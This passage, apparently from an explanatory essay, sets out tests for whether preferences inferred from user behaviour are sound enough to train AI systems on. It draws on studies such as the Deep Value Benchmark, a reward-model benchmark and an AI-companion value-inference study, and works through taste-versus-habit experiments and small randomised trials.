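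Sometimes the model predicts the wrong thing. To find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, many American healthcare providers used models that predicted each patient's future costs. Jacobs and Wallach discuss research by Obermeyer and colleagues, who found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. Costs depend on access to care as well as on need, and only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. A test on held-out records could have missed this, because the model might have predicted costs very well. Clicks have the same weakness as a measure of what people want, since they also depend on what the app shows them.

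Averages can hide errors too. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one of which picks option A 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' rates will still correctly predict that people pick A 50 per cent of the time overall.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reviews three kinds of *stress test* for behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't test. A developer can apply all three to a model of preferences by comparing its performance across subgroups, trying it on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, and changing one feature of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have used such tests in medical imaging and clinical prediction, among other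 fields.

### Seven tests, in order

| Test | Error it can reveal | Data needed | What to do after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit the records and exposure | Accidental taps, shared accounts, missing menus | Entries that users have confirmed, and a record of what scrolled into view | Repair the logging or drop the affected entries |
| 2. Compare with random behaviour | A consistency test that almost anyone would pass | The real menus, with simulated choices | Collect choices from more varied menus |
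| 3. Recover known preferences | A method that mistakes a bias for a taste | Simulated people with planted preferences and biases | Change the choice model, or use only the results it gets right |
| 4. Refit on new samples and later periods | Scores or groups that depend on one sample or month | New users, and at least two periods | Merge or discard unstable groups, and let scores expire sooner |
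| 5. Predict choices after a random change | Habit or ranking effects that look like taste | Defaults or rankings that the service changes at random | Add habit and position to the model, or stop treating the taps as preferences |
| 6. Compare with considered judgement | Preferences that people don't endorse | People's views on reflection, before they see the model's account | Find out why they differ, and leave the disputed preference out of the objective |
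| 7. Optimise on a small scale | A measure that stops tracking value once a system maximises it | A randomised trial, with outcomes that the objective doesn't include | Stop the trial and revise the objective |

The first four tests are established practice, although in different fields. Survey researchers check answers against official records, economists simulate random shoppers, statisticians try out methods on artificial data, and psychologists repeat their questionnaires. Psychologists also compare questionnaire scores with other measures, and online services run randomised trials. The last three tests use these methods for a less established purpose, to decide whether a developer should train a system on an inferred preference. That use, the order of the tests and the responses to failure are a synthesis, and developers have no agreed standard to follow.

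The order puts tests on existing or simulated data before tests that affect users. It also saves effort, because a randomised experiment can't be interpreted properly if the log doesn't show what people saw.

The simulated users in the comparison with random behaviour should include some who always tap the top item and some who repeat their last choice, because a test that can detect random clicking may be unable to detect these habits.

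Planted biases make the third test much more informative. Suppose a developer simulates people who like news more than football, with utilities of 1 and 0. Half the time they choose by the logit formula, and half the time they tap whatever is at the top. Each screen has one item of each kind, and the app puts football at the top of 80 per cent of screens. These people will tap football 53 per cent of the time, so a logit model without a position term will wrongly show a slight preference for football. Adding a position term correctly shows a preference for news, but gives a utility difference of about 0.66 instead of 1 because the term represents the wrong kind of position effect. In cases like this one, the developer could trust the model's ranking but not its estimate of how strong the preference is.

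Refitting can reveal arbitrary choices by the analyst as well as unstable tastes. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that calculated each claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period. When two monthly pay cheques fell in the same period, the system counted both as one month's income and cut the person's benefit. Its developers could have found the error by starting the period on different days and comparing the results. An app developer can similarly move the boundaries of the weeks or sessions that go into a score. For latent profiles, refitting on longer records can help expose spurious groups, because the number of such groups tends to keep growing as the records get longer.

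### A forced switch from A to B

Two models can fit a log equally well but predict very different behaviour if something interrupts the pattern of choices. Suppose someone has chosen A over B ten times in a row. This could fit a taste model, in which he prefers A and chooses it with probability 0.9 every time, or a habit model, in which he has no preference and repeats his last choice with probability 0.9.

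Once he has made his first choice, both models give his other nine choices the same probability, 0.9⁹. Both also predict that he will choose A next time with probability 0.9. As long as he keeps choosing A, more log entries can't show which model is right.

Now suppose the app removes A for one evening, so he has to take B. From the next evening on, he can choose freely again.

| Evenings after the forced switch | Chance of choosing B, taste model | Chance of choosing B, habit model |
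|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 82% |
| 5 | 10% | 66% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

The habit model makes a choice of B on the first free evening nine times as likely as the taste model does. If he chooses B, an analyst who had thought the two models equally plausible should give habit a probability of 90 per cent. A second B the next evening would raise that to about 99 per cent, but a return to A would cancel the first result. An analyst who can observe only one free evening should use the first, because the habit model's prediction moves back towards an even split on later evenings.

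A service can also use the switch to estimate the share of people who act from habit, h. Suppose it tries the switch on 500 people who have always chosen A, and 34 per cent choose B the next evening. If 90 per cent of people acting from habit and 10 per cent of people who prefer A choose B after the switch, then 0.1 + 0.8h = 0.34, so h is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The service still couldn't identify the people who act from habit. Of the 170 people who chose B, about 135 would be acting from habit, and the other 35 would prefer A but happened to choose B that evening.

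Ines needs a slightly different experiment because she may tap whatever is at the top. If the app removed football for one evening and then put it back at the top, she would return to it even if she didn't care about it. The app could instead offer her only the election report one evening. The next evening, it could put the recipe first, the election report second and football third. She would then probably tap football if she likes it, the election report if she repeats her last choice and the recipe if she taps whatever comes first.

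Someone might also stay with B because he has discovered that he likes it, as some London commuters seem to have done with their new routes after the Underground strike. The app could check by making him take A for one evening. He will probably go back to B if he now prefers it, or stay with A if he acts from habit.

### Separating a value from a surface feature

Developers can test language models in a similar way, by finding two explanations that always coincide in someone's past choices and then testing the model on choices where they differ. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain her treatment, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learns what she values will recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that learns the surface pattern will recommend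 only family doctors.

The benchmark uses 11 values, six of them moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It also uses 20 surface features, such as formal or informal address, that people had rated as shallow. In one example, a user repeatedly prefers an AI agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback to one that corrects past errors and gives little feedback. The model sees up to 40 such choices in its prompt. It then has to predict whether the user would choose an agent that avoids harm but gives little feedback, or one that corrects errors and gives frequent feedback. (The "training" consists only of these examples, and doesn't change the model itself.)

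A model's score is the share of its predictions that follow the value, so guessing would give 0.5. The table also shows scores on a smaller set of questions for which Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the prompt.

| Model | Standard prompt | Told to follow underlying values | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
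| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The average with the standard prompt was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. More examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Scores varied between values, from well below average for keeping promises to 0.51 for tradition.

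The user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, so these scores don't show that the models made mistakes 70 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that follows the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores. The low scores are harder to excuse when the prompt included an instruction to follow the user's underlying values, because that instruction made clear which explanation to prefer.

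The models seem to have trouble working out which value is involved. When the researchers named the user's preferred value, the models picked the matching option 95 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. But the researchers didn't give people the main test, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. People might also notice the frequent feedback first.

*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested some newer and much stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 series and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a related task. The models had to take a preference that a user had expressed and apply it to a new situation where the same reason applied. They did worse at this than at following the preference in the original situation, so the difficulty hasn't disappeared, although this task didn't set a value against a surface feature. With a reminder in the prompt, several models, including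 DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better in the new situations than they had in the original ones without a reminder.

Reward models need similar checks. *RMGAP* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks failed to show whether reward models capture different users' preferences. It tests whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that suit the preference in a user's request, and whether its judgements stay the same when the user words that preference differently. A reward model that always scores polite, detailed answers highest might do well on an ordinary benchmark but fail the first test.

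### People judge an AI's account of their values

An inferred preference can persist after a forced switch even if the person would rather not have it, so a developer has to ask the person whether they want it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people in their twenties to chat with an AI companion over about a month. The companion ran on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a curious friend and no mention of values. Participants also completed a 57-question survey that measures 19 values on a six-point scale. A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

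The model's answers matched the participants' own 30 per cent of the time and came within one point 64 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17 per cent of the time and come within one point 44 per cent. Real answers tend to cluster, so some simple guesses would do better than that, and the model's advantage is smaller than it looks. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

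The participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the survey and one from the model's answers. Fifteen of the 20 thought the survey chart represented them better. Some of the others realised they had misread survey questions, so model error wasn't always the reason the charts differed.

Yun and colleagues also included deliberately bad accounts, which is a useful check on politeness and vagueness. Participants saw four unlabelled AI answers to each of several questions and rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. On questions that they had written themselves, the average ratings were:

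- 4.8 for answers based on their chats
- 4.6 for answers based on their survey scores
- 3.7 for answers based on random values
- 2.3 for answers designed to be the opposite of theirs.

A developer who tested only the first kind of answer might take a rating of 3.7 as a modest success, but an agreeable answer based on random values can score just as high. With 20 people, the gap between the chats and the survey is too small to mean much. The ratings also reflect both the content and the style of an answer, so imitating someone's style could raise the score without capturing their values.

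The model sometimes treated a person's failure to mention something as evidence about his values. One man gave his country's security 5 out of 6 in the survey, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. The same mistake is easy to make with a behaviour log, where someone may never have opened an item because she never saw it. After reading the model's explanation, the man began to agree with the model. Yun and colleagues see this as a danger, because people can abandon their own views after reading a fluent explanation. A developer should therefore record people's judgements before showing them the model's account.

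By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is better evidence that the experience was persuasive than that the model was accurate, and Yun and colleagues distinguish perceived from actual alignment. They recruited the participants through personal and professional networks, and chats contain reasons and feelings that a log of taps does not, so the method would transfer to an app more easily than the scores would.

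### Trying out the objective on a small scale

Even an objective that passes all these tests can go wrong once a system starts to maximise it. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that used models based on pupils' test scores to help decide which teachers to keep. This encouraged teachers to teach to the test and schools to manipulate their scores, which made the scores a worse measure of teaching.

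A developer can look for such effects in a randomised trial. The trial should measure some outcomes that the system isn't maximising, preferably ones that people report later. Suppose 1,000 users get an app that maximises the new objective, and another 1,000 keep the old app. The objective is 10 per cent higher in the first group, but only 55 per cent of that group say the next morning that they spent the evening well, compared with 60 per cent of the second. If the new objective made no difference to how people felt, a gap that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. The developer should stop, even though the objective rose.

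"Small scale" should mean few users, because a trial of weak optimisation can be misleading. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, where tempting content is also better content, a trial that changed the ranking slightly would have passed, even though maximising engagement eliminated the user's benefit. The developer therefore has to keep the group small, increase the strength of optimisation in steps, and keep measuring.

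### Unstable judgements, consent and new situations

People's considered judgements are also unstable, as repeated questions in the kidney study showed. One of Yun and colleagues' participants thought she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale because she was Korean. It may seem odd to use these judgements to correct preferences inferred from behaviour, since both are unreliable.

But an imperfect measure can still expose an error in another, and the developer can find out how reliable people's judgements are by asking twice. If repeated judgements correlate at 0.7 and repeated scores from the log at 0.8, even two measures of the same thing would correlate at only about 0.75, the square root of 0.7 × 0.8, so a correlation of 0.6 would be fairly good. If someone gives a different answer each time, the developer should record that the person has no settled view. Repetition won't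 reveal a consistent error, such as a man always overstating his love of classical music. Scoring a model against later choices, by contrast, rewards it for copying people's biases, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries. It makes sense to collect both judgements and later choices, and to investigate where they conflict.

In experiments on users, a forced switch deliberately withholds something a person may want, which is a much more serious problem for a health plan than for a football clip. Yun and colleagues had approval from a university ethics committee, and their participants gave informed consent and were paid. Even so, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values. The chats also contained information about relatives and flatmates who had not agreed to take part.

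Asking for consent can change the result, because Ines may think harder than usual about what to tap if she knows that tonight's screen is an experiment. The app could ask her in advance whether it may vary her screen on a few unannounced evenings, and let her withdraw at any time. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone. Unplanned interruptions, such as a strike or an item going out of stock, can provide some of the same evidence without an experiment. If there is no acceptable way to test an important preference, the developer should treat it as untested and not train a system to act on it without asking the user.

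No finite set of tests can cover every new situation. If a model passes 300 tests on randomly chosen situations, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than about 1 per cent of situations drawn in the same way. That bound may not hold for a new feature, a different country or an election year. The developer can reduce the risk by training several models that fit the log equally well but rely on different explanations, and looking for situations where their predictions differ. For example, the taste and habit models make the same predictions for every ordinary evening but different ones after an interruption, so the app could ask Ines what she wants to see when she returns after two weeks without it.
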